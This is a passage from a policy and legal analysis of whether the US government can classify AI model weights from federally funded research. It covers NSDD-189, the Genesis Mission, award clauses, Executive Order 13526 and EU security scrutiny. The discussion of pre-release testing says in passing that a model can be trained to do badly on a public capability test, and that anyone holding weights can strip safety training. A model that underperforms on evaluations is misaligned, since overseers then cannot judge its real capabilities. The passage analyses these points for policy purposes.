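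The Genesis Mission is much larger and more mixed. Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which directed the Energy Department to build a computing platform and use federal data to train scientific models. The order requires the platform to follow the applicable classification rules. It also tells the department to vet users strictly and set policies on licensing and trade secrets, but it contains no promise to publish weights.

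In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced $320 million for computing, models and robotics (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). It later offered another $293 million for research teams (MeriTalk, *DOE Announces $293M in AI Research Funding Under Genesis Mission*). In October 2026 it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Every award apparently gets a research security review, though this comes from an AI-generated summary of a department webinar hosted by MIT (2026).

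No single classification fits all 297 projects. In one of the October awards, MIT leads work on the basic physics of particles, which is clearly fundamental research. In another, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital simulation of its demonstration fusion device to improve how the device runs. That looks like industrial development, and the company will presumably want to keep some of the results to itself.

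The directive may not cover Genesis-Science-1, the first model in the open initiative, despite a firm promise of openness. The release will include the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company is obtaining the computing power and training the model. National laboratories supply scientific material and help test the results. Neither partner has announced any amount of public funding. If Arcee is paying for the training, the weights may not be "federally-funded", and it is unclear whether a company counts as one of the directive's "laboratories". Arcee did not appear to have released the model by October 2026.

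The project's main security checks come before training. Laboratory material must pass the Department of Energy's release review, and the department examines "rights and handling" when outsiders offer data (Department of Energy, 2026). These checks should keep secret documents out of the model, but they wouldn't catch an ability that emerges from harmless data during training, as happened in the example.

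The national laboratories are also building models. The directive covers these laboratories, since its background section refers to "universities and federal laboratories". Much of the work goes through the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which shares in the $320 million and has a team for partnerships and intellectual property, according to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026). Experts from all 17 laboratories are developing "mission-ready" models for the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration. They plan to release open tools and benchmarks for testing the models, which is less than releasing the weights. The nuclear agency separately asked in late 2025 for ideas on AI "for national security", as AIP reported. A laboratory's climate model could easily be fundamental research, but a model it trains for weapons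 work is not, even if the same people build both on the same machine.

When academics train a model on a public supercomputer, their universities may pay the salaries while the government supplies only computing time. That time has value, so it is reasonable to call the work federally funded. But the directive's duties to review research apply to a "grant, contract, or cooperative agreement", and an allocation of computing time may be none of these. The conditions of access are also still developing. In March 2026 a group at the Department of Energy (2026) was preparing a plan for cybersecurity and for vetting the users of its science cloud, though vetting users doesn't by itself restrict what they publish.

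The easiest case is a model that a company trains with private money and installs at a federal laboratory. The weights remain proprietary, and the directive doesn't cover them. It still wouldn't cover them if the company published them. Reflection AI, which Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) named as a model provider to the national laboratories, specialises in open weights, but releasing a model openly doesn't make it the result of federally funded research. Discoveries that the laboratory's scientists make with the model, however, may well be fundamental research.

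| Programme | Funder and sum | Who trains the model | Release promise | Security terms | Fundamental research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMAI | NSF, $75 million; NVIDIA, $77 million | Ai2, with four universities | Weights and training data | None announced | Probably. Ai2 studies and publishes its models, but plans a service. |
| Genesis Mission research awards | Energy Department; $159 million in the October 2026 awards | Universities, laboratories and companies | No general promise in the founding order | User vetting; applicable classification rules | Depends on the project. Some is basic science and some is industrial development. |
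| Genesis-Science-1 | Energy Department and Arcee; no sum announced | Arcee | Weights, report and demonstrations | Review of material before training | Doubtful. The results will be open, but the public funding is unclear. |
| National laboratories' own models | Energy Department; part of $320 million | Teams from 17 laboratories | Open tools and benchmarks | Platform rules; some work serves the nuclear weapons agency | Doubtful as a group. The purpose of each model decides. |
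| Academic models on public computers | Government computing time; value varies | University researchers | Usually the researchers' choice | User vetting plan in preparation | Usually, if the team publishes. Whether computing time is federal funding is doubtful. |
| A company's proprietary weights at a federal laboratory | The company | The company | None | Set by the company and the laboratory | No. The training was private and proprietary. |

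Most doubtful cases depend on facts already in the agency's and recipient's files, such as who paid for the training run and the award's terms on release. Cases in which a laboratory uses federal money to adapt a company's weights are harder to judge. The adaptation may be fundamental research, but the resulting file also contains the company's work, and the laboratory may be unable to publish its own work without disclosing the company's.

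## Deciding on classification before the award and reviewing it during the work

NSDD-189 requires agencies to consider classification before making an award and to review awards periodically afterwards. The White House set no procedure for either duty. How agencies carry them out depends on the classification order, the agency's own rules and the terms of the award.

### Before the award

Programme officers, who select and supervise research awards, are usually the first to notice a security problem in a proposal. Most of them lack original classification authority, and some agencies may have no official who holds it. NSF said in its 2002 grants manual that it had no such authority and did not normally support classified projects. If that is still true, an NSF programme officer who worries about a proposed model can decline to fund it or refer the question to another agency.

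The main evidence at this stage is the proposal itself. Research on making aircraft harder to see on radar has an obvious military use, but a general-purpose model trained on public text and code may have many possible military uses, none of them obvious. The official can learn more from existing models. In the example, the agency could have asked how good other models with about 70 billion parameters were at finding software flaws, and how much better the universities expected theirs to be.

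If the agency decides against classification, the directive doesn't require it to record why. A short note in the file would still be useful, because when the test result arrived in month 18, the note would show whether the agency had already considered this risk and accepted it.

### How the decision enters the award

Awards for unclassified research can still mention classification. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026) describe its awards as intended for "unclassified, publicly releasable research", but add that a lead researcher who is concerned that results may be classifiable should promptly notify the programme officer. A university that accepts these terms can't later claim it had no notice of the possibility, although NSF states in the same article that it doesn't expect classified results. These conditions apply to grants, and a cooperative agreement like the one in the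 example would have its own.

The Energy Department has used a blunter clause in its research awards, which lets the department review the work at any time to decide whether to classify it. The department also handles Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that is classified from its creation without any official's decision. A team that trained a model on nuclear physics could therefore produce classified results before anyone had reviewed them.

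Defense contracts can include a Disclosure of Information clause, which universities call the 7000 clause after the last digits of its number. It forbids the contractor to release unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval, unless the information is already public. In 2013 the Defense Department changed the clause to carry out Young's and Carter's memoranda. The clause now exempts projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research under NSDD-189.

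Under the department's procedures in *PGI 204.4*, the officer makes this determination when the project is added to the contract's statement of work, either before the award or during a later modification. The determination can cover the whole contract or a specified part. For example, an officer could treat a team's small experimental models as fundamental research and leave the main training run under the 7000 clause. The determination lifts only the clause's ban on disclosure, so the work could still be classified.

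If the work is classified from the start, the department attaches a security specification, DD Form 254, to the contract. The form lists the clearances and safeguards the contractor needs and identifies the guidance on what is classified and at what level. The department can revise the form as the work changes. An open project has no such form, so an agency that decides to classify its weights partway through has to supply these requirements and guidance then.

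### How universities respond to restrictive clauses

Universities read award terms closely and often refuse them. In August 2003 the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, set up a task force with COGR to collect restrictive clauses from proposed awards. The task force's 20 member universities had reported 180 clauses by the end of February 2004. Norris analysed 138 of them in *Restrictions on Research Awards*, leaving out clauses in classified contracts and in awards that companies or foundations funded with their own money.

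Norris counted 105 limits on publication, including 47 uses of the older version of the 7000 clause, which had no exception for fundamental research. The other 33 clauses mostly restricted the participation of foreign nationals. The table shows the outcomes, based on a separate tally in the same report that sorts a few of the clauses differently.

| Type of clause | Total | Accepted as proposed | Reworded | Award rejected | Still in negotiation |
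|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7000 clause | 47 | 18 | 19 | 3 | 7 |
| Other limits on publication | 51 | 11 | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 33 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Limits on access to data | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 138 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 23 |

Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 cases in which a university accepted the 7000 clause. More than half of all the clauses, 77, came from companies passing Defense Department terms down to a university. Of the 74 cases for which the universities gave timings, 22 took more than three months. In one, a university and a company spent seven months agreeing on wording about publication, and then the Defense Department told them that no foreign nationals could work on the project.

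Norris had no count of awards without such clauses, so the survey can't show how common they were. The universities were not a random sample, nearly all the clauses were in contracts rather than grants, and the 7000 clause has since changed. The survey is better evidence of how universities behave when they see the terms in advance. They bargained over most of the clauses and gave up 15 awards. A university that first hears about classification 18 months into the work is in a much weaker position to bargain.

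### Reviewing the work in progress

Agencies don't appear to publish how often they review awards for classification or how many they classify as a result. An agency mostly learns about a project through ordinary grant administration.

NSF requires a progress report every year, at least 90 days before the end of the budget period. Between reports, recipients must notify NSF of significant developments, including those that "produce different beneficial results than originally planned". NSF may also visit the project at any reasonable time. If NSF pays a grant in instalments, each instalment depends on NSF accepting the latest report.

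If the award in the example had the same reporting terms and 12-month budget periods, the universities would owe their second report by about month 21, so a discovery in month 18 could go unreported for three months. They should probably report it sooner as a significant development, though they could argue about whether an unplanned ability to find software flaws is "beneficial".

None of this is a classification review. A programme officer reads a progress report to see whether the team is on schedule, and may know nothing about computer security. To carry out duty (b), an agency could add a question to the report about new abilities not foreseen in the proposal, and send worrying answers to someone who understands them and has access to an official with classification authority. This would add little work for the great majority of awards, where the answer would be "none".

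### The 30-day rule for grantees

Section 1.3(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out a procedure for researchers who think they have produced something that should be secret. The order still supplied the classification rules in 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post by ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system.

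The section covers employees, contractors and grantees who have no authority to classify. A grantee that believes information it produced requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to an agency with an interest in the subject and the authority to classify it. That agency must decide within 30 days. For a model that finds software flaws, the agency might be the National Security Agency or the Department of Homeland Security rather than the one that funded the work.

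The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin (presumably when the agency receives the information) or what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Classification requires a decision, so the weights don't become classified just because the agency fails to respond, but a sensible university would still want a written answer before publishing.

Protecting the information in the meantime is difficult on a campus with no secure computers. At a minimum, the team would have to stop releasing checkpoints, let fewer people access the files and avoid describing the finding in ordinary email. NSF's conditions don't mention these steps, so a researcher who followed them exactly would notify the programme officer but might keep sharing the checkpoint.

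The rule's larger weakness is that it depends on what the grantee believes. A team that has publicly promised an open model has a strong incentive to conclude that its results are harmless. The rule also doesn't apply if the agency raises the question itself, as in the example. The agency then has no 30-day deadline, and the universities could wait months to learn whether they may publish.

### Why a model is hard to judge in advance

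A team can measure a model's abilities only once it has at least partly trained the model. Before that, the team has to forecast them, and some things are much easier to forecast than others.

Developers are good at forecasting a model's average error in predicting text. The error falls along a fairly smooth curve as they use more computing power, so they can train small models and extend the curve to larger ones. OpenAI forecast the final error of GPT-4, released in 2023, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. It also forecast how often the model would solve a set of programming exercises, but found some other abilities hard to predict.

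An official deciding whether to classify a model needs to know about particular abilities, and the model's average error is a poor guide to them. One reason is that steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a sudden jump in the whole task. Suppose that exploiting a software flaw takes ten independent steps and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power), while a larger model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60%. A team that measures the separate steps in its small models would get some warning, but only if somebody had thought to test for that task.

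The model's abilities also keep changing after training. A team can train it further on examples of software flaws, give it tools for running code, or let it work on each problem for longer. Any of these can raise its score, so a test of the weights as they stand may understate what an attacker could do with them. Anyone with the weights can also undo the model's safety training. The agency therefore needs an estimate of what a competent outsider could do with the weights on a modest budget.

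Recent federal policy for the strongest models also relies on testing them late in development. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to a model 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order also creates classified benchmarks for advanced models, according to Mullick's *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (2026). If officials could reliably tell from a developer's plans what a model would be able to do, they would need these tests much less.

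### An early decision or a late one

The argument for deciding early and sticking to the decision is that people rely on it when students choose thesis topics and foreign researchers move to the country. By month 18 in the example, half the period has passed, and the universities have spent about $30 million if their spending has been even. Classification at that point would probably shut out most of the students and nearly all the foreign staff. Universities that had seen this happen elsewhere might avoid public money for their most ambitious models.

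The main argument for a late decision, and a strong one, is that the evidence doesn't exist any earlier. If an agency could classify only before the award, a cautious official would classify any model that might turn out to be dangerous. Many harmless models would then be secret from the start or never get funding. Universities can probably keep more of their research open if officials can wait for the evidence, provided that late classifications stay rare.

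A late decision also achieves less if the project has been publishing throughout. Suppose the universities had released a checkpoint in month 15 that was nearly as good at finding flaws as the month-18 checkpoint. Classifying the later one would disrupt the whole project and keep very little from an attacker. An agency that wants to keep the option to classify has to consider the release schedule when it makes the award.

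The agency should set the procedure for deciding on classification before the award, since it already knows which abilities would worry it. It can't yet decide whether to classify the weights because it doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

### Terms short of classification

An award could require the team to test its checkpoints for a few named abilities before releasing them, and to notify the agency if a score passes an agreed level. For the project in the example, the terms might look like this:

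- The team tests the model at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and again before release.
- Each test includes a modest amount of further tuning, so that it measures what an outsider could achieve.
- A score above the agreed level obliges the team to notify the agency within a week.
- The agency then has 30 days, the period in the classification order, to start a classification review or tell the team that it won't.

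NSF already does something similar for dangerous biology. It rarely funds work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but when it does, it adds special conditions to the award. These include a risk mitigation plan that both NSF and a review body at the institution must approve. The recipient must monitor the research as it proceeds and keep its review records for three years after the project ends. An AI version would need different expertise, but universities are used to the arrangement.

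These terms have to comply with the directive's ban on restrictions that lack a statutory basis. A duty to test and notify complies fairly easily, because it gives the agency the information it needs for its periodic review and leaves the team free to publish. A duty to wait for the agency's permission doesn't comply, and universities would fight it as they fought the Pentagon's scheme in 1984. A fixed 30-day pause falls between the two. It resembles the 60-day comment period in the Corson panel's gray area, which Reagan's directive did not adopt. It is safest for the universities to offer the pause voluntarily in their proposal, though they should still check whether it affects their exemption from export controls.

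The new federal benchmarks may be the best tests available, but if they are classified, a university team without clearances can't know what it has to pass. A public test would be a fairer trigger, and the agency could then run the classified one on any model the public test flagged. However, a team can train its model, deliberately or not, to do badly on a public test.

### How Horizon Europe decides

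The European Union has a more detailed procedure for Horizon Europe, its main research funding programme. Every applicant answers yes-or-no questions about classified information and possible misuse of the results, according to Horizon Europe's *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025). If the EU has already flagged the topic as sensitive, any proposal good enough for funding then undergoes a "security scrutiny". Proposals on other topics undergo it only if a preliminary screening finds a likely problem. National security authorities of the participating countries carry out the scrutiny and decide which parts of a project need protection, according to *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, a page by HaDEA, one of the EU agencies that manage the grants.

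The scrutiny can end with the proposal being cleared, given conditions or rejected as too sensitive to fund. Any conditions become part of the grant agreement, and may classify particular results or limit who can see them without classifying them. Misiak (2026) explains in *Security Appraisal* that the EU's "sensitive" category covers, for example, information on vulnerabilities in existing systems. A model that found such vulnerabilities could fit that description. NSDD-189 ruled out this kind of middle category in the United States, but the EU can use it because recipients agree to it when they sign.

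Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2021/259* (2021), the funding body for a grant that involves classified information estimates how much the work will involve, or sets the highest level it may reach, before inviting proposals. It must also approve a guide to what is classified before it signs the grant. If the work involves the upper two of the three classification levels that the EU will fund, the funding body can't sign until at least one member of the consortium has a security clearance for its premises. A European consortium working at those levels therefore has some secure premises before it begins classified work, whereas the three American universities might have none in month 18.

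According to the 2025 presentation, the classification of results may change during a project or after it, and the results of projects that have ended may also be revised. *Secure Societies SC7 Calls 2019*, a presentation on the previous EU programme, was stricter about the grounds. Officials could raise or lower a classification only in "duly justified cases", through an amendment to the grant agreement and with the Commission's written approval. Recipients also had to report any change in the security context immediately. EU Grants' *Security issues information (Security section)* (2022), the form for Horizon Europe applicants, likewise requires the funding body's written approval for changes.

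These rules mostly stop recipients from changing a classification on their own. They are less clear about what happens if the Commission wants to classify the results of an open project and the universities object. Both sides normally have to agree to an amendment, but the Commission may terminate a project that breaks the security rules. A national government might also classify the work under its own law. The Commission seems to have anticipated this, because its standard text for calls makes recipients responsible for checking that national classification won't hinder the project.

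American agencies could copy the questionnaire and the scrutiny by security experts without changing NSDD-189, since both would help them fulfil their duty to consider classification before the award. But the European procedure has the same weakness when applied to AI. Even an applicant's honest answers about the model in the example would not have revealed an ability that appeared 18 months later.

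## Testing whether the weights can be classified after training has begun

Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, still appears to be the classification order in December 2026. ISOO was applying it in August, when it issued new procedures for the panel that hears appeals. The order's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), were still in effect in July, and no replacement seems to have followed. An official should check again on the day of the decision. Lauren Harper noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the classification system rests almost entirely on executive orders, so a president can change most of the rules without Congress.

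The order applies in the same way before and after an award. An official can classify weights in month 18 of a project, but only if all four of these conditions hold:

- the official has original classification authority;
- the government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it for the government, or controls it;
- the information falls into one of eight listed subject categories;
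- the official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

In the example, the agency can probably meet the subject-matter requirement and find someone with the authority to classify the weights. It needs better evidence of damage than a single test. The universities' best argument is about ownership and control of the weights.

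### Finding an official with the authority

The president and vice-president can classify information, as can agency heads and other officials whom the president designates. They can delegate this authority up to a stated level, so an official authorized to classify information as Secret can't classify weights as Top Secret. Everyone with the authority must take classification training each year, including on how to avoid classifying too much. Anyone who misses it loses the authority until they complete it, unless the agency grants a waiver.

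A funding agency with no official authorized to classify information can apply for that authority. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency's head sends a request to ISOO's director, who has 30 days to pass it to the president with a recommendation, but the president has no deadline. Referring the weights to an agency that already has the authority would usually be quicker. That agency need not have funded the research, because the condition on ownership and control refers to the government as a whole.

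Deciding which agency should act could still take time. The 2003 version of the previous order, *Executive Order 12958*, had ISOO's director choose the agency when responsibility was unclear. Obama's order omits that step. If the model finds flaws in both military and hospital software, several agencies could claim the decision or try to avoid it.

### Whether the weights fall into a listed category

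One of the eight categories is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Weights that can find flaws in widely used software fit it fairly easily. Another category covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure that relate to national security. A list of flaws the model found in a power company's software fits this category better than the model itself does. A biology model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall under the category for weapons of mass destruction.

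Trump's recent orders make it harder for a university to argue that a model's strong hacking ability has nothing to do with national security. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI introduces. It also sets up classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", in a passage quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. A presidential memorandum that month directed agencies to guard the most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). But these are general statements about AI, and an official still has to connect them to a particular file.

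If the agency used a classified test in month 18, the score might be classified under the rules for that test while the weights remained unclassified. The official should therefore decide separately whether to classify the score, any list of flaws, and the weights.

The universities can't defeat classification by pointing out that they trained the model on public text. The order allows an official to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard and that no item reveals on its own. It is doubtful that a set of weights is a compilation, since training does much more than gather documents in one place. But the official doesn't need that rule, because the weights are new information.

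### Damage that the official can describe

The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official doesn't have to write down the damage when making the decision, but must be able to do so if someone challenges it. Writing it down first is better, because an official who can't describe the damage probably shouldn't classify the weights.

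In the example, "the model has advanced cyber capabilities" describes the model but not any damage. A better description would be that an attacker with the weights and a modest computing budget could break into a named type of system faster than its owners could repair it. The test in month 18 supports only part of this description, because it didn't cover exploiting flaws.

The official should also ask how much the release would add to what attackers can do. If criminals can already download a model equally good at the task, publishing another does little further damage. Defenders could also use the weights to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The order doesn't require an official to weigh the public benefits of openness when classifying information, but if defenders would gain about as much as attackers, it is harder to say that national security would suffer.

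An official determined to classify the weights will often find a way to meet this condition. Harper called "damage to the national security" a vague phrase and most classification decisions subjective. In her example, the State Department approves a document for release and the CIA insists that it stay secret. But Reagan's rule on doubt no longer applies. Under the Obama administration's order, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, though nobody has a right under the order to enforce this rule in court.

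The order also prohibits classifying information to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. An agency therefore can't classify the weights to protect American companies from a free competitor. It also can't classify them for six months just to finish its tests, unless the existing evidence already meets the standard for classification.

The damage from releasing weights may not last long. The regulations require the official to try to identify a date or event within ten years when the information will stop being sensitive. An event would suit weights better than a date. For example, the classification could end when someone else publishes a model that performs equally well on the same test.

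### The clause on basic research

Under the order, officials may not classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". Jimmy Carter included this protection in his 1978 classification order, seven years before NSDD-189. Reagan kept it in 1982, though he made classification easier in other ways, and later presidents have kept it too.

The clause covers less than the directive's definition of fundamental research, because it omits applied research. The order doesn't define "basic", but federal agencies generally use the word for work that seeks new knowledge without a particular application in view. Training ten small models to learn how the choice of data affects them would qualify. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the example less clearly qualifies, since the universities intend other people to use it.

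Even basic research loses the protection if it is clearly related to national security. The word "clearly" sets a higher bar than the category for scientific matters, which requires only that they relate to national security. Suppose a team trains a model to sort images of galaxies, and an official thinks the method might one day help analyse satellite photographs. The official could perhaps fit the model's weights into the category, but the clause would keep them unclassified because the connection is speculative.

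What people know about the weights also matters. In month 12 of the example, nobody knew that the model would be good at finding software flaws, so a university could have said that its weights had no clear connection to national security. By month 18, making that claim would be difficult. So the clause is most useful to a university when an agency is worried about AI in general but has no evidence about the model in question.

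### Why a licence is not control

The condition on ownership and control determines how far classification extends beyond the government's own files. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the system as limiting access to "information held by the federal government". The order itself also covers information that others produce for the government. No published ruling appears to apply this condition to model weights.

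It is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a 2024 legal paper, argues that copyright probably doesn't protect them, because an automated process creates them and they are functional. A university could still keep its weights as a trade secret, or own the disks that hold them. The government-wide rules for grants and cooperative agreements give the recipient title to intangible property, so the agency in the example can't simply claim the weights.

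Those rules do give the government a royalty-free licence to use, for federal purposes, copyrightable works made under the award. This licence may not apply to weights if copyright doesn't cover them, but another provision entitles the government to obtain, use and publish data produced under the award. Weights are probably data in this sense.

Neither right amounts to control, which the regulations define as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or its successor, "to regulate access to the information". In the example, the universities originated the weights. A right to publish data is an odd basis for keeping it secret. A licence lets the government use the weights, but the universities can still give copies to other people.

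The order's definition of government records supports the same conclusion. It includes records that a grantee creates or keeps if the agency controls them "under the terms of" the grant. If federal money were enough to give an agency control, the definition would not need to mention the terms. A university should therefore check its award for any clause that lets the agency decide who may have the weights.

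In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court considered a similar question under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records. Federal grants had funded a long university study of diabetes treatments, and the government had a right to the raw data but had not obtained it. The court held that the data were not agency records. The case concerned public access, not secrecy, so it doesn't settle how to read the classification order. But an agency would look inconsistent if it refused a public request because a university's files weren't government records, and then classified the same files as government information.

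The agency's best reply is that the order requires grantees to submit information they think should be secret, which would be pointless if the government could never classify a grantee's results. The government can sometimes classify them, since some grantees work with government secrets and some awards give the agency control. But the agency that receives the information still has to check all four conditions.

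The government's security manual for contractors sets a stricter test. Information that a contractor produces outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified material the contractor was allowed to see, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Carter's 1978 order had a similar rule for non-government research, but the current order omits it. The manual doesn't bind a university that has no security clearance, and lawyers could argue about whether a licence is a proprietary interest. Still, it would be strange if the government had more power over an open university project than over a defense company's own research.

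An agency could request a copy of the weights, restrict access to that copy, and then argue that it controlled the information wherever it was stored. That reasoning would let the government classify any private document by first obtaining a copy, so the control condition would exclude almost nothing.

The condition excludes some weights. When the government restricted a private company's models in June 2026, it relied on export law, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered a scheme for classifying AI research, including research done outside the government, and concluded that Congress would have to pass a law. They based the scheme on the Atomic Energy Act, whose rules on Restricted Data don't depend on government ownership. Publicly funded weights fall between a company's private model and the government's own files, so whether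 they meet the condition depends partly on the details of the funding.

### How the type of funding changes the answer

Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency should use a contract when it is mainly buying something for the government's own use, and a grant or cooperative agreement when it is mainly supporting a public purpose. This distinction is directly relevant to whether the recipient produced the weights "for" the government.

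| Arrangement | Who usually has title to the weights | The government's usual rights | Is the ownership or control condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Recipient | To obtain, use and publish data from the award | Probably not, unless a term gives the agency control over access |
| Cooperative agreement | Recipient | The same, and agency staff may take part in the work | Doubtful; depends on the staff's role and the terms |
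| Contract | Usually the contractor | Broad rights to use and release data, and sometimes to approve its release | Usually, because the contractor produced the weights for the government |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | Usually the government | Ownership of data and software that the laboratory produces under its contract | Yes, for weights that laboratory staff trained under that contract |
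| Computing time only | User | Set by the user agreement | Probably not |

A cooperative agreement, the type of award in the example, is the hardest to judge. It has the same data rules as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. If government engineers wrote the training code or ran part of the training, the government helped produce the weights, which may satisfy the condition. Attending meetings and approving milestones are much weaker evidence. The agency's files should show which of these its staff did.

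Under the standard data clause in civilian contracts, the government gets "unlimited rights" in data first produced under the contract, which let it use and release the data for any purpose. Defense contracts generally give it unlimited rights in software developed entirely at public expense, and narrower rights if the contractor paid part of the cost. Like the rights under a grant, these rights don't automatically let the government stop the contractor from publishing. But if the agency bought the work for its own use, it doesn't need that power to meet the condition.

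A research contract can be less clear. Suppose an agency orders a report on how models learn, and a university trains a model to write it. The university might say that it produced only the report for the government and that the weights were a by-product. The contract's list of deliverables would be good evidence of whether the weights were also produced for the government. If a Defense Department contract includes the 7000 clause, which requires an officer's approval before the contractor releases information, the agency also has some control over access. A written finding that the project is fundamental research lifts that restriction, so the agency can no longer cite it as evidence of control.

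Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are run by universities or companies under contract. The standard contract terms give the government ownership of technical data and software first produced under the contract, although the department can let the contractor claim copyright and release the results. A laboratory that trains a model with its own staff will therefore find it hard to argue that the weights aren't government information. The situation is different when a visiting professor uses the laboratory's computer, or when a company brings in weights it has already trained.

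A gift of computing time gives the agency the weakest claim. The government's computer performed the calculations, but the researchers designed the model and supplied the data. The operator can close an account or delete files, but control over the machine isn't necessarily control over the information stored on it. Some user agreements do give the government rights in the results, so a researcher should read the agreement before moving a training run to a federal machine.

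An agency that lacks control of the weights can't easily acquire it after training has begun. It needs control, or one of the other connections to the government, before it can classify the weights, but NSDD-189 prohibits it from restricting unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows the restriction. The agency could offer to buy the weights, or the universities could agree to change the award. If the universities refuse, the agency can't impose a new access rule on unclassified research and then cite that rule as proof of control.

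### Weights that other people already have

The order limits the reclassification of information that the government has declassified and released to the public "under proper authority". The agency's head must approve reclassification in writing, one document at a time, and find that it is necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage", a higher standard than the one for initial classification. It must also be reasonably possible to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

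Under the regulations, information is recoverable only if the agency knows most of the people who have it, can contact them and can keep it from spreading further. If the information was on the internet, the agency must consider how often people accessed it and whether they copied or publicized it. Weights on a popular download site would fail this test, since they are put there for people to copy.

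After someone requests information under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may still classify it if it has never been officially disclosed, but only document by document. The agency's head, deputy head or senior official in charge of classification must take part in the decision or direct it. A journalist who requested the month-18 checkpoint could therefore force the agency to involve a more senior official, but only if the agency had a copy. The request wouldn't reach weights held only by the universities.

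Neither rule fits weights that a university published lawfully and that nobody had ever classified. An official can't reclassify something that was never classified. The agency might argue that the order sets no special limit in this case, so the four ordinary conditions are enough. The universities could answer that it shouldn't be easier for the government to classify public research than to reclassify its own declassified information. The universities' reading makes more sense, but the order's text doesn't settle the question.

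The gap matters less than it seems because the order requires an official to expect damage from unauthorized disclosure, and one more disclosure of a file that thousands of people already have would do very little. Under the order, classified information stays classified after someone leaks it. That rule would help an agency whose secret weights a thief had posted online, but it doesn't cover weights that were unclassified when their makers released them.

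Publishing one version of a model doesn't decide the status of the others, so an official should name the exact files a decision covers. If the universities had already released a checkpoint in month 15, the official could count only the additional damage from releasing the month-18 checkpoint. That damage could still be large if the model acquired its skill with software flaws between those months.

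### The example in four states

Suppose further tests show that the model in the example can exploit software flaws as well as find them, and that an official with the right authority can describe the damage. Suppose also that the agency's staff attended planning meetings and approved milestones but didn't help train the model. The award doesn't say who may have the weights.

If the only copy of the unreleased checkpoint is on a federal machine, the agency can probably classify it. The government already has the file, has been involved in the project, and is entitled to obtain the data. The terms for using the machine probably also let the operator block access. The weakest part of this argument is that it treats control of the computer as control of the weights. If the terms only cover who may log in, the universities could ask for their file back, and the agency would have little to rely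 on except its part in the project. The arguments for and against classification would then be almost equally strong.

If the same checkpoint is on a university's cluster, the agency probably can't classify it. The universities trained the model, own the results and decide who gets a copy. The agency can request a copy and keep it private, but this doesn't give it authority over the original. The universities' weakest claim is that they didn't produce the weights for the government. If the proposal promised a model for federal agencies to use on their own networks, the award would look more like a purchase, whatever it was called.

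Now suppose the universities have given the weights to 40 approved researchers, each of whom signed an agreement not to pass them on. If the copies came from the university's cluster, the agency still probably can't classify them, because sharing them didn't give the government control. If they came from the federal machine, and the agency had control before the universities shared them, it probably still can, because giving the weights to 40 named people doesn't make them public and the universities can supply the researchers' addresses. The agency's case is weakest on whether it can recover the copies. The researchers made their agreements with the universities, not with the government, and those who work abroad may have no duty to return anything to a US agency. If even one researcher keeps a copy and shares it, the classification will achieve very little.

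Once anyone can download the weights, the agency almost certainly can't justify classifying them, because it doesn't know who has them and can't get them back. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reports that Meta, a company with plenty of lawyers, sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model but gave up as the copies spread. The weakest point in this conclusion is that the order doesn't expressly prohibit classifying information for the first time after it has become public. If an official did that, professors with security clearances could have to avoid a file that their students could download. The agency would do better to consider the next checkpoint, if the universities haven't released it.

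## Restricting the weights under other laws

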